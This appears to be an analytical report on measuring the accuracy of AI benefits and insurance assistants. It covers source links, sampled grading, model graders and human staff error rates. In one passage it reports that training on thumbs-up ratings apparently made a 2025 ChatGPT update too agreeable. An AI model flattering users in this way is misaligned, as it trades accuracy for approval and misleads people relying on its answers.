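Pokharel and colleagues tried to make the search find the deciding passage. About 20 certified specialists in medical coding went through 172 plan documents and marked the passages that determine whether each procedure is covered, and the researchers trained a search model on their choices. They then tested several systems on 814 procedure codes in each of seven other plans:

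| Method | Coverage decisions that were right |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 with the whole plan document | 82% |
| GPT-4.1 with passages from the trained search | 92% |
| GPT-5-mini or o3 with passages from the trained search | 94% |
| Explicit rules built from those passages | 87% |

In a test on procedure codes, GPT-4.1 made fewer than half as many mistakes when it received a few well-chosen passages instead of the full document. So giving an assistant the complete plan does not ensure that it will use the right clause. Assistants may well do worse on customers' questions, which are vaguer.

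The explicit rules in the last row handle conditions differently. A model translates each section of the plan into if-then statements, and ordinary software applies them. This approach is cheap to run and shows exactly which rule produced a result. But the model can drop a condition while writing the rules. In 73.5 percent of the errors, the software applied a rule whose logic was wrong, mostly because the model had left out a relevant attribute. Longer text seems to make the translation harder. In *Towards Robust Legal Reasoning* (2025), four models translated parts of a Stanford health insurance policy into logic, and three did worse on the longer and more complex part.

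Tennessee's two-stage rule for newborns would suit this method. Software applying it would have to prompt for the date of birth, and could link to the passages on both the deadline and the start date. An ordinary assistant might link only to the passage on the 60-day deadline, which would support "you have 60 days" but leave out the limit on backdated cover.

### How often people open the link

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot their own questions and rate how much they trusted the answers. Some answers had no citations, and others had one or five, which were either relevant or taken at random from other people's questions. Participants checked the citations for only 193 (9.8 percent) of the 1,976 answers that had any. They trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, even when the citations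 were random, but they trusted answers with relevant citations most. They trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one.

Participants also gave lower trust ratings to answers whose citations they checked. Ding and colleagues take this to mean that people check citations when they already doubt the answer. If so, links have the same weakness as the option to ask for a person, because a fluent wrong answer raises no doubts.

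People seldom check an answer's references, even when their task is to judge the answer. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to evaluate the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems. Hover and click rates for references stayed below 25 percent for every system. ChatGPT's references got the most attention, with hover and click rates of about 22 and 12 percent. The students' satisfaction ratings were still mostly above 4 out of 5.

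People click even less in ordinary web searches. Pew Research Center found that Google users who saw an AI summary clicked on an ordinary search result in 8 percent of visits. They clicked on a source inside the summary only 1 percent of the time, according to The Decoder's *Pew finds that only 1 percent of users click a source link*, which reports that Pew's data covered 900 US adults in March 2025. A parent with a hospital bill at stake would probably check more often than someone looking up a film, but none of these studies shows how much more.

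Readers who open a linked document may also struggle to understand it. *A Human-Centric Evaluation of a Retrieval-Augmented Generation System* (2026), which studied an assistant that explains insurance contracts in Quebec, notes that a project to simplify the province's standard car insurance policy took nearly four years. The paper describes its conclusions as sound for educated readers but advises caution in applying them to insurance customers in general.

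### More accurate, or only more trusting?

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 physicians 16 dermatology questions each and required them to look at the sources behind an assistant's answers. The physicians first answered alone, then saw the assistant's answer with its sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong.

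Physicians were much more likely to change their answer when a source seemed to support the assistant's. When the assistant was right and the physician had been wrong, physicians switched to the right answer 77 percent of the time if they thought a source supported it, and 34 percent of the time if they did not. But when the assistant was wrong and the physician had been right, physicians kept their own answer in only 8 of 23 cases where a source seemed to support the assistant, compared with 23 of 25 where none did.

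Those last numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign support at random, so the wrong answers that seemed to have support may have been more persuasive for other reasons. Still, page 41 of last year's document could plausibly have the same effect on an officer who correctly remembers that the window is now 30 days.

Other evidence is more favourable to links. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* also tested incorrect claims, and people tended to judge these as less accurate when they came with citations. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed studies of how people use AI advice and found that people tend to rely less on wrong answers that cite sources. They think this is because sources make answers easier to check.

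These findings are compatible. A reader who opens the link can see whether the assistant misread the page, but if the page is outdated or leaves out an exception, the link makes the wrong answer more convincing. Links should therefore help more in firms that keep their documents current.

### Why links are still worth having

Without a link, the parent would have to find the plan document, then the right page, before they could spot a mistake. A link reduces this to one click, and even a few customers who click can alert the firm to an error that affects many others.

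Source links help reviewers more than customers. Suppose 50 answers are wrong and each has a link. For 25 of them, the linked page contradicts the answer, and for the other 25 it agrees with the answer but is outdated or incomplete. If customers open 10 percent of the links, they will see a contradicting page for two or three of the 50 answers. A reviewer who opens every link before sending the drafts will see all 25 contradicting pages. To catch the other 25 errors, she would need information the links don't provide, such as a list of this year's changes.

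Firms can also make links easier to use. Ouyang and Narechania found that people hovered over references more often than they clicked, so it may help to show the quoted sentence beside the answer, with the plan's name and year. A parent who asks in 2026 and sees "Summary plan description, 2025, page 41" might at least wonder whether the document is current. If the plan year starts in July, the label should give the exact dates.

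Links also leave a record. If three parents receive the same wrong deadline, and all three answers link to page 41, the firm knows which document to remove and can search for everyone else who received that link. This works only if the firm keeps a copy of the page as it was on the day of the answer. If the employer replaces the file at the same address, the old link will open the new text, and the answer will look like a misreading of a page the assistant never used. The record can also count against the firm. Air Canada's chatbot linked to the page with the correct rule, and a tribunal still held the airline responsible for the wrong answer.

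## Checking a sample of answers afterwards: what it can establish

A firm that keeps copies of its answers can also have people grade some of them later. Suppose an assistant gives a million answers a year and 1 percent of them are wrong. If graders check 300 answers picked at random, they will find about three of the 10,000 wrong ones. Even if the firm calls those three customers in time, nearly 10,000 others will still have a wrong answer and no warning.

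The three errors can help later customers more, because their causes have probably affected other answers too. If one came from last year's physiotherapy summary, the firm can delete that file and search its records for everyone else who was told "30 visits". This works only if graders find the cause. *AskALCF* (Jiang, Keceli and colleagues, 2026) describes software that looks for the causes of errors made by a support assistant at a US supercomputing centre. The software checks separately whether the retrieved passages contained what the user needed and whether any stored document did, because a failed search and a missing document need different repairs. Its diagnoses matched those of three experts on 108 of 150 exchanges at first, and on 123 after the researchers revised it using experts' written reasons.

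### What 300 clean answers show

Suppose the graders find no errors in their 300 answers. The error rate could still be above zero, because a random sample can miss rare errors by luck. If a share p of all answers is wrong, each random answer has a 1 − p chance of being right, and the chance that all n of them are right is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p that brings this chance down to 5 percent:

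(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

If graders find no errors in a sample of n answers, and n is larger than about 30, the 95 percent upper bound on the error rate is close to 3/n. With 300 error-free answers the bound is 1 percent, so the result is compatible with up to 10,000 wrong answers in a million. The true number may be much lower, but lowering the bound to 0.1 percent would take 3,000 error-free answers. If the graders find three errors in 300, the best estimate of the error rate is 1 percent and the upper bound rises to about 2.6 percent.

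The calculation works only for a random sample of all the answers the firm wants to describe. Three hundred answers from a quiet week in March can't bound the error rate during open enrolment, when people ask different questions.

### Errors the graders miss

The bound also assumes that graders notice every error in the sample. If they notice only 70 percent of errors and find none in the sample, the bound rises from 1 percent of answers to 1/0.7, or about 1.4 percent. In Biro's experiment, the doctors who checked AI-drafted replies caught about a third of the faulty ones. If graders did no better, the bound would be about 3 percent.

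Graders should do better than that, since no customer is waiting for them. But they need the current plan document and the customer's record, or last year's summary could mislead them as it misled the assistant.

A firm can estimate how many errors its graders miss by having two people grade the same answers separately. Suppose each finds 14 errors in 1,000 answers, and 10 of these are the same. Each has found 10 of the other's 14, or 71 percent, which suggests that the sample contains about 20 errors, of which the two graders together found 18. The true number is probably higher, because both graders are likely to miss the same plausible wrong answers. The firm could get a second estimate by planting errors in the sample, a method it can also use to test reviewers.

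The firm should report how well the two graders agree, but a plain percentage makes them look more consistent than they are. They agree on 99.2 percent of answers, mainly because nearly all the answers are right. If each had marked 14 answers as wrong at random, they would still have agreed on about 97 percent. Cohen's kappa corrects for this chance agreement. It is 0 when graders agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they agree completely. For these two graders, it is 0.71.

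### Rare topics with serious consequences

If questions about enrolling a newborn make up 2 percent of the total, a random sample of 300 contains about six of them. The 3/n shortcut is too rough for so few answers, but if graders find no errors in those six, the full equation gives an upper bound of 39 percent on the error rate. An assistant could therefore get more than a third of newborn questions wrong and still pass the check. If the graders notice only 70 percent of errors, the bound rises to 56 percent.

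*AGO AI Quality Gate* (2026) describes a release check that an IT consultancy uses for clients' RAG systems. The check calculates a separate range for each group of questions. One of its four possible verdicts is "not evaluable", which would fit a sample of six answers about newborns.

The firm can fix this by sampling each topic separately. If graders find no errors in 60 newborn answers, the upper bound on the error rate for that topic falls to about 5 percent, and if they find none in 300, it falls to 1 percent. To get an overall rate, the firm must then weight each topic's result by its share of all answers. For example, suppose graders find 15 errors in 150 newborn answers (10 percent) and 3 in 150 answers on everything else (2 percent). Pooling the two samples gives an error rate of 6 percent. But newborn questions are 2 percent of the total, so the overall rate is 0.02 × 10 + 0.98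 × 2, or about 2.2 percent.

Potential harm is a better guide than frequency to which topics need the most checking. A mistake about a deadline can leave a baby without cover, whereas one about how to get a new ID card means an extra phone call. An assistant that gives a million answers a year would give 20,000 about newborns. At five minutes each, a firm could grade all of them in about 1,670 hours, roughly one full-time job. If a reviewer graded each answer the next day and the firm called to correct any mistake, the parent who asked on day 35 could still choose a Marketplace plan. For a few high-risk topics, then, checking answers afterwards and calling back can protect the person who asked.

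Software that sorts questions by topic will miss some relevant ones here, as it does in escalation. The firm can find more by using its enrolment records to identify employees who recently added a child, or tried to, and reading what they had asked the assistant.

Like the results of pre-release tests, a sample's result is valid only until the plan or the assistant's model changes. If models also do the monitoring, changing one of them can make earlier results invalid too. *Re:CAP* (2026), a method for monitoring retrieval in live systems, requires teams to rerun their earlier sample after upgrading either of the models that produce its warning signals, because the old readings no longer apply.

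### Complaints, ratings and repeat calls

Customer feedback costs much less than grading, but it comes mostly from people who have noticed a problem. Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong. Ten are plainly useless, and the other 40 look fine. If a fifth of the people with useless answers complain, the firm receives two complaints. It could then fix all ten useless answers, see complaints fall to zero, and still have the 40 wrong answers that nobody noticed.

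Customers often fail to notice wrong answers. *But it sounded confident*, a study of medical advice from chatbots, found that people did not always recognise inaccurate advice, and in some scenarios many agreed with it. *Feedback by Design* (2026) reports that users under deadline pressure, or with little at stake, barely checked a chatbot's output before passing it on. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants who received no outside confirmation of the errors were less easily persuaded by false claims, but did not become more sceptical of the assistant.

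Rating buttons may also miss serious problems. In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026), participants readily used the thumbs buttons for unhelpful or irrelevant answers, but some didn't use them when the problem seemed more serious, especially if they saw the buttons as a simple vote. A thumbs-down is still worth following up because it usually means something went wrong, as OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy* notes. But OpenAI also thinks that training on thumbs data may have helped make a 2025 ChatGPT update too agreeable. A benefits firm that adjusts its assistant to raise its ratings could likewise make the answers more agreeable without making them more accurate.

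Repeat calls can come months late, as with the physiotherapy limit. The firm would learn more by starting from each refused claim or late enrolment and looking up what the assistant had told the customer. This would find many errors that customers could not see, but only those that led someone to file a claim or try to enrol. An employee who is wrongly told that the plan doesn't cover physiotherapy may never file a claim, so there would be no refusal to trace.

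### When a firm evaluates every answer

Most institutions can afford to review only a small fraction of conversations by hand, according to GPTadvisor, which sells an automatic evaluator to financial firms. So when a firm claims to evaluate every answer, the grader is normally a second model.

Avante advertises "100% of responses evaluated" and "0% hallucination tolerance" for its benefits assistant, Carly. According to Avante's *Unmatched AI technology for benefits*, the company evaluates each response "in real time" for accuracy, safety and citation quality. Responses that fall short go to human review "after delivery", and Avante and the employer then decide what to do, which may include contacting the employee "if deemed necessary". So people review only the answers that the evaluation flags, and only after the employee has received them.

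Avante does not disclose whether people or software evaluate the answers, though the speed implies software. It also gives no figures for how many wrong answers the evaluation catches, how many answers it flags, how soon a person looks at the flagged answers, or how often anyone contacts the employee. "0% tolerance" describes a policy towards the errors Avante finds, so it does not indicate how many errors Avante misses. The company's other figures, 93 percent satisfaction and 97 percent of inquiries resolved, do not measure accuracy either.

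An employer may be able to get more information, since Avante's *Responsible AI Policy* commits the company to tracking performance for each employer and reporting it regularly. In *The Benefits AI Question Every HR Leader Should Be Asking*, Liebel (2026) tells employers to ask vendors exactly where people check outputs before employees see them. Liebel runs a rival vendor, Nayya, and gives no error rates for Nayya's product. An employer could ask both companies how many answers people graded last quarter, how they chose those answers, and how many were wrong.

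Using a model to evaluate every answer can still miss errors. Suppose a firm has delivered 1,000 answers, 50 of them wrong, and the model flags 70 percent of the wrong answers and 10 percent of the right ones. People then review 130 flagged answers, of which 35 are wrong and 95 are right. The other 15 wrong answers pass as checked, and the 35 errors that are caught have already been delivered.

### How well model graders agree with people

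Model graders do best when they are given the correct answer. Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025), in *Judge's Verdict*, had 54 models and three human experts grade 1,994 answers, mostly from RAG systems, against reference answers. The experts agreed with one another at an average kappa of 0.80, and the best models agreed with the experts at 0.81. In *Benchmarking Agents in Insurance Underwriting Environments* (2026), a model grader with reference answers agreed with one expert annotator on more than 95 percent of 100 cases. But a firm has no reference answers for most questions put to a live assistant, and if it had them, it could send those to customers instead.

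Even with an answer key, models tend to err by grading too strictly. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), which tested questions about statutes, a model grader agreed with people on 88.3 percent of answers. It wrongly failed 10.8 percent of all answers and wrongly passed 0.9 percent. It caught 97 percent of the wrong answers but also failed 15 percent of the right ones. If 50 of 1,000 benefits answers were wrong, a grader like this would flag about 190, of which 48 would be real errors. That is excellent protection if the firm has the staff to review all 190. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) found the same tendency, with 66 of 624 answers graded too strictly and 5 too leniently, mostly because the answer key was incomplete.

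Without an answer key, a grader's accuracy depends heavily on whether it sees the source documents. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty items a grader flags and the share of sound items it passes, where 0.5 is chance. Three models scored 0.57 to 0.59 without the source and 0.78 to 0.80 with it. The most expensive model cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, but paying more did not make up for the missing source. In one case, an assistant had replied that its passages did not give the cost of adding a second floor to a house. A grader that saw only the reply passed it three times. When given the passages, it found a price per square foot in the first one. Similarly, if an assistant wrongly said that a benefits plan did not answer a question, the reply would look reasonable to a grader that had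 not seen the plan.

People also disagree about whether a source supports an answer. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o's judgements with those of human assessors on whether cited passages gave full, partial or no support to sentences in RAG answers. They matched on 56 percent of 6,742 judgements. The human assessors found no support in 35 percent of cases, and GPT-4o in only 18 percent. This gap may not mean that GPT-4o was too lenient, because another person who rechecked 537 cases agreed more with GPT-4o (a kappa of 0.27) than with the first assessors (0.07). On a separate set of topics, assessors who could see GPT-4o's label matched it 72 percent of the time. They may have found the label helpful or deferred to it, so human graders should mark answers before they see the model's label.

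Results from specialist fields conflict on whether a model can grade answers as experts do. *CQA-Eval* (2025) found that GPT-4o could agree with medical experts about correctness as well as the experts agreed with one another, though it recommends using the model only to supplement them. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), a model's marks on a Polish legal exam differed substantially from the examiners'. A firm that uses a model as a grader therefore has to test it on the firm's own benefits answers.

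Unusual plan rules deserve particular attention in that test. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced the right answers in four answer keys with plausible alternatives and told models to grade by the new keys. GPT-4o's grading accuracy fell by 8 to 22 percentage points, while GPT-5's fell by at most 1.3 points. The models often rejected an answer that matched the new key but contradicted what they had learned in training. They might reject a correct answer about an unusual plan rule for the same reason.

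Adding more models may not help, because they often make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 84 high-confidence errors by a specialised grading model, and the middle verdict of three language models repeated 73 of them. Consistency by itself is not a good sign either. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites a study in which two small models gave highly repeatable scores that correlated only weakly with people's.

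The closest case to a benefits help desk is a support assistant at a Romanian agency that funds rural development. Mușetoiu (2026), in *RAGAL*, had a much larger model grade the assistant's answers against how staff had resolved the same tickets. The first results implied that 60 percent of answers contained hallucinations. A person read 20 of the verdicts and found that the grading instructions were at fault, because they led the model to penalise the assistant for proposing a fix that staff were supposed to carry out. After Mușetoiu rewrote the instructions, a person judged about 76 percent of the next 21 verdicts sound. The agency now uses the averages to decide where to look, and a person must confirm any single verdict before the agency changes a document because of it.

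### Correcting the model's score

People can also correct a model grader's overall score by grading a small sample of the same answers. From that sample, the firm estimates h, the share of wrong answers that the model flags, and a, the share of right answers that it flags. If the model flags a share f of all answers, then

error rate = (f − a) / (h − a)

In the earlier example, the model flagged 130 of 1,000 answers, a raw error rate of 13 percent. With h = 0.70 and a = 0.10, the formula gives 0.03/0.60, or 5 percent, which is the true rate.

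*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes a simpler alternative called prediction-powered inference, which adjusts the model's score by its average gap from the human grades. For example, if the model passes 86 percent of the human-graded sample and people pass 94 percent, the gap is 8 points. If the model passes 87 percent of all answers, the estimate is that 87 + 8, or 95 percent, are right.

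The first formula is sensitive to small errors in its inputs when few answers are wrong. If people estimated *a* from their sample as 12 percent instead of 10 percent, the estimated error rate would fall from 5 percent to 1.7 percent. To estimate *a* to within two percentage points, they would have to grade about 860 correct answers. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that corrected estimates can become unstable when the human sample is small.

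Using the human grades alone may be better. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches for seven model graders on a benchmark of people's preferences between chatbots. With the same number of human grades, human grading alone was more precise for all seven, though a model grader did help on an easier benchmark. By the paper's formula, if 5 percent of answers are wrong and people grade 300 at random, the margin of error with human grades alone is about 2.5 percentage points. Correcting the 70 percent grader with those 300 grades gives a margin of nearly 6 points, even if the model grades an unlimited number of answers. A grader that caught 90 percent of wrong answers and flagged only 1 percent of right ones would reduce the margin to 1.5 points.

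The correction also assumes that the model grades live answers as well as it graded those in the human sample. That may be false if the sample came from last year's plan, or if the model catches most errors about deductibles but few about newborns. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) has a version that allows the grader's reliability to differ between groups of answers, but the firm then needs human grades for each group. Until a firm has a grader that rarely flags correct answers, it will usually learn more about its error rate from 300 random answers graded by people. It can still use the model to pick more answers for people to check, as long as it keeps those out of the random sample.

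## Published error rates for assistants and for human staff

A firm that has people grade 300 random answers gets an error rate it could publish. Most published figures for insurance and benefits assistants come instead from a test on prepared questions, which is easier to run and is often done by the people who built the assistant. None of the insurance or benefits figures below is a residual error rate, so it matters what the testers asked and who graded the answers.

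### Insurance assistants

The clearest figure for an insurer's own assistant comes from *Introducing Axlerod* (Bradley, Hastings and Ahmed, 2026). The researchers, from Dakota State University, built Axlerod with Safety Insurance, which sells car, home and business insurance in three New England states. Axlerod uses Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to answer questions from independent insurance agents, who then deal with the customer. The researchers sent it 1,200 scripted questions, worded in various ways, about randomly chosen policies and checked the replies against known answers. Axlerod answered 1,118 correctly, or 93.2 percent.

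| Question | Right answers |
|---|---|
| What is this person's policy number? | 80.7% |
| Which vehicles does this policy cover? | 93.7% |
| Is this policy on automatic payment? | 99.0% |
| What billing plan is it on? | 99.3% |

The percentages are consistent with 300 questions of each kind, in which case 58 of the 82 errors would have occurred in searches for a policy number. Bradley and colleagues attribute most of those 58 to common names. An agent who sees the wrong address on the screen can often catch such an error, but a vehicle missing from a list is harder to notice. Axlerod got about 19 of 300 vehicle lists wrong.

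Each of the four questions has a single correct answer in a database. Axlerod can also search the insurer's manuals, but the accuracy test did not ask what a policy covers. Answering "Does my policy pay if my son was driving?" requires reading the policy and applying it, so the 93.2 percent score is weak evidence of how often Axlerod would get that right. The paper argues that agents are a safer audience than customers because they can detect invented answers. That is plausible for a garbled policy number, but the caseworkers and doctors in the experiments described earlier missed most of the wrong suggestions they saw.

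Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested insurance knowledge much more broadly in *An Industrial-Scale Insurance LLM Achieving Verifiable Domain Mastery and Hallucination Control*. They work for Ant Group, the Chinese financial technology company that built both the insurance model, INS-S1, and the main test. The test has 39,166 items from sources such as exams and regulations, and a language model grades the open-ended answers. The larger version of INS-S1 scored 90.1 out of 100, compared with 84.2 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 82.5 for DeepSeek-R1 and 79.4 for GPT-4o. Those three models are now old, and current ones would probably do better.

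The same version of INS-S1 has a "hallucination rate" of 0.6 percent on a general benchmark from another company, Vectara. A firm could truthfully advertise that number even though the model dropped nearly ten points on insurance questions. Such tests count statements that the supplied text does not support, so an answer that repeats last year's physiotherapy limit from an outdated document would pass. The phone agents in *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* misquote policies 0.6 percent of the time in the developer's tests, but their hallucination rate is 0.01 percent. An employer whose vendor quotes a hallucination rate should also ask for the share of wrong answers.

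### Assistants for public benefits

Nava, a company that builds software for government services, has a chatbot for benefits caseworkers. Gosciak and colleagues tested it on the multiple-choice questions from their experiment with caseworkers, and it got 85 percent right. The National Science Foundation supported the research, though one of the researchers works for Nava.

When Gosciak and colleagues put 89 of the questions to the chatbot in open-ended form, its accuracy fell from 85 to 76 percent. They think the ambiguity of open-ended questions explains part of the drop. Customers' questions are also open-ended and ambiguous, so 76 percent is the better guide to how a chatbot like this would do in use. However, the test questions were deliberately hard, and an assistant that mostly gets questions like "What is my deductible?" should do better.

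This is also the closest thing to a direct comparison between an assistant and staff. On the sets of 45 questions that the caseworkers took, the chatbot would have scored between 76 and 82 percent, while caseworkers without suggestions averaged 49 percent. The comparison favored the chatbot, though, because it finds its answers in a store of vetted documents, whereas the researchers had asked the caseworkers not to look anything up.

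Nava then tried the chatbot in real work for 14 weeks with 61 caseworkers at six organisations in Los Angeles County. Chen and colleagues report that about 65 percent of those with access used it, sending an average of 14 prompts each, and that use declined over time. Forty percent of respondents would recommend it to colleagues. The chatbot's answers averaged a 10th- to 12th-grade reading level, above the recommended 8th grade but easier than the policy manuals.

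The summary of the pilot gives no error rate for the live answers. The caseworkers could have sent at most about 560 prompts, and at five minutes per answer, one expert could grade the answers in a little over a work week. According to Nava PBC, some caseworkers stopped using the chatbot partly because they feared its rules were outdated, and they asked for a visible "last updated" date on every answer.

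#### Accurate but incomplete

Georgetown University's tests, reported in Digital Government Hub's *AI-Powered Rules as Code*, measured omissions separately. Researchers asked 2024 models about food assistance (SNAP) and Medicaid in several states. They first tested GPT-4o and the web versions of ChatGPT and Gemini without supplying documents. Then they gave GPT-4o the official manuals through retrieval and ran 19 prompts for each of 12 manuals, 228 in all. They scored the answers from 1 to 5.

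With the manuals, answers averaged about 4.5 for accuracy and 2.5 for completeness. At most 42 percent of the answers based on any one state's manual for either programme scored 4 or 5 for completeness, and none of those based on Michigan's food-assistance manual did. Completeness was slightly higher without the manuals, at 2.8 to 3.0, although the prompts differed. Some manuals run to more than 1,000 pages, so retrieval can easily miss a condition in another chapter.

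In one case, the researchers asked GPT-4o who could get food assistance in Georgia. Its list of criteria included an age range of 53 to 59 and a household member under 18. The source passage was apparently about work rules for particular groups. A 30-year-old who read the answer might not apply.

The two people who graded the answers were not experts in the states' policies, and the models are more than two years out of date. The report also converts its scores to percentages, so 4.2 out of 5 becomes 84 percent. Even the lowest possible score converts to 20 percent, so a score of 84 percent does not mean that 84 percent of the answers were right. The Beeck Center's *The Digital Benefits Network and Massive Data Institute Experiment with AI* (2025) dates the release to March 2025.

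Current models do better on some of this, but not well enough to be conclusive. The best model on Vals AI's public-benefits test, mentioned earlier, scored about 77 percent in October 2026. *Advancing Language Equity in Chatbot Design for NJ's Public Services* (Singh, Rutgers University) found, qualitatively, that some states' existing food-assistance chatbots struggle with nuanced eligibility questions and perform inconsistently in Spanish.

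Such results age quickly, as an older study shows. In *ChatGPT, What Is a Deductible?*, Langston, Charness and Boot (2023) quizzed four assistants on Medicare and compared them with a large sample of beneficiaries. ChatGPT-4 and Google's Bard did significantly better than the beneficiaries, and the Google Assistant voice service did worse. Outperforming beneficiaries is a low standard, since they are the people who need to ask.

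### What a firm can publish about live answers

Outside insurance, the technology company T-Tech has published the kind of figures that benefits firms could publish. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant there that answers questions about a referral programme, which pays customers bonuses for inviting friends. Like a small benefits plan, the programme has rules on exclusions, amounts and deadlines. Typical mistakes included confusing the inviter with the friend and leaving out when a bonus would be paid.

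The company's quality assessors reviewed live conversations and found at least one error in 9.3 percent of the assistant's interactions, compared with 25.9 percent for the older bot it was to replace. In a separate review of 722 conversation segments, 0.7 percent had a critical error (95 percent confidence interval, 0.3 to 1.6 percent). T-Tech had required the assistant to stay below 5 percent. The assessors work for the company, which is a weakness, but outsiders can see what they counted because the company published the figures.

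The earlier trial is good evidence against relying on containment rates, the share of conversations an assistant closes without a person. Stoianov and colleagues tested several versions of the assistant with live customers. One version had a containment rate of 82.2 percent, similar to the 84.4 percent of the version they chose, but assessors found critical errors in 3.1 percent of the first version's conversations and 0.9 percent of the chosen version's.

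UnitedHealthcare has given a containment rate for Avery but no accuracy figure. It says it tracks accuracy and completeness, so it should have the data to give one. Avante's satisfaction and resolution rates and eHealth's caller ratings don't measure accuracy either.

### What employees report

Nayya's *1 in 4 Employees Who Followed AI Benefits Advice Faced Unexpected Costs* (2026) is one of the least informative sources on errors in benefits advice, though it is the most quotable. Nayya sells a benefits assistant that competes with general chatbots. In April 2026 it surveyed 995 full-time employees with benefits, and 51 percent said the guidance they had received from general AI tools "wasn't completely right".

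This is a share of people, and it can't be converted into a share of answers without knowing how many questions each person asked, which Nayya's announcement does not give. Suppose a chatbot gets 5 percent of answers wrong and each employee has asked it 14 questions. The chance that all 14 answers are right is 0.95¹⁴, or 49 percent, so 51 percent of employees would have had at least one wrong answer. With only two questions each, an error rate of about 30 percent would produce the same result, so the survey is compatible with either rate.

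Self-reports can also undercount or overcount errors. Employees who never found out that an answer was wrong could not report it, and some who received an unexpected bill may have blamed the chatbot for a rule they had misread.

The text reports that more than one in four employees who followed AI benefits advice that "turned out to be incorrect" had unexpected costs of $100 or more. The headline leaves out that restriction and refers to employees who followed AI benefits advice in general. If half of those employees had received wrong advice, the share of all followers with such costs would be closer to one in eight.

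A general chatbot without the employer's plan documents will probably do worse than an assistant that has them, but the survey can't show how much worse because it did not test Nayya's product or anyone else's. Almost all the employees (98 percent) also said that AI was easier to understand than their official plan materials. People are more likely to act on a wrong answer if it is easy to understand, but employers could still learn something from this result about how they write their plan summaries.

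### How often human staff are right

The best evidence on the error rates of human staff comes from test callers who ask questions they already know the answers to. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, did this several times with Medicare. For *Medicare* (2004), GAO staff made 420 calls to the 1-800-MEDICARE helpline, asking each of six common questions 70 times. In 2006 GAO made another 500 calls to the helpline. The same year, for *Medicare Part D* (2006), it called ten of the largest companies selling Medicare drug plans and reached a representative 864 times.

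The most recent study, *Accuracy of Medicare Information Provided by State Health Insurance Assistance Programs* (Dugan, Peterson and colleagues, 2025), examined counsellors in the State Health Insurance Assistance Program, a federally funded service that gives free advice on Medicare. Mystery shoppers aged 55 and over consulted the counsellors between September 2023 and August 2024. Two foundations, the Commonwealth Fund and Arnold Ventures, paid for the study, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *New Findings from Boston University in the Area of Health and Medicine*.

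| Test | Right and complete | Right but incomplete | Wrong | No useful answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAO, helpline, July 2004 | 61% | Counted as wrong | 29% | 10% |
| GAO, helpline, 2006 | About two thirds | 3% | 18%, plus 8% that did not fit the question | 5% |
| GAO, drug-plan call centres, March 2006 | About one third | About half, together with wrong answers | See left | 15% |
| Dugan and colleagues, counsellors, 2023–24 | 40.0% | 34.3% | 6.7% | 18.1% |

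Averaged over the questions, the counsellors' error rate ranges from 6.7 to 41 percent, depending on how omissions are treated. Only some of the omissions would mislead a reasonable person. When shoppers asked what a particular private Medicare plan cost, 48 percent of counsellors gave accurate but incomplete information, and few mentioned that shoppers would also have to pay the premium for Medicare's own medical insurance, an omission that misleads people about cost. When shoppers asked how traditional Medicare differs from the private plans, 89 percent of counsellors were right but incomplete and none was wrong. Most of those omissions were probably harmless, since a full list of the differences is long.

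When asked whether a certain doctor was in a plan's network, 65 percent of counsellors gave no substantive answer, for instance by telling the shopper to contact the plan, which is unhelpful but safe. On some other questions, counsellors were confidently wrong more often. About 11 percent told shoppers with employer cover that they must join Medicare or would be enrolled automatically, and 21 percent gave wrong information about long-term care to shoppers who also had Medicaid.

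Dugan and colleagues' shoppers attempted 306 consultations and completed 184. Every in-person visit succeeded, but nearly half of the telephone attempts failed, most often because nobody called back. When failed attempts are included, only about one attempt in four would have produced a complete and accurate answer to a typical question.

The difficulty of a question affects people's error rates as much as software's. The ten drug-plan call centres answered completely and accurately 20 to 60 percent of the time on questions such as which plan would be cheapest for someone taking eight named drugs. GAO's *Medicare* (2004), a separate report from that July, covers calls to the centres that answer doctors and other providers. Of 300 responses to four policy questions, 4 percent were correct and complete.

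#### Why official monitoring gives higher figures

Medicare's own routine monitoring of its helpline showed accuracy above 90 percent while GAO was making its calls, including about 94 percent in one month. For that same month, a stricter study commissioned by CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, found accuracy between 39 and 69 percent on questions about the new drug discount card and benefit.

Those questions were new and probably harder than average, which explains some of the gap. GAO found that scoring also contributed, because monitors could pass a call if the representative gave some correct information, even if it was not enough to answer the question. Monitors also scored each employee without tracking which questions staff as a group got wrong, so they couldn't tell from the results which script needed rewriting.

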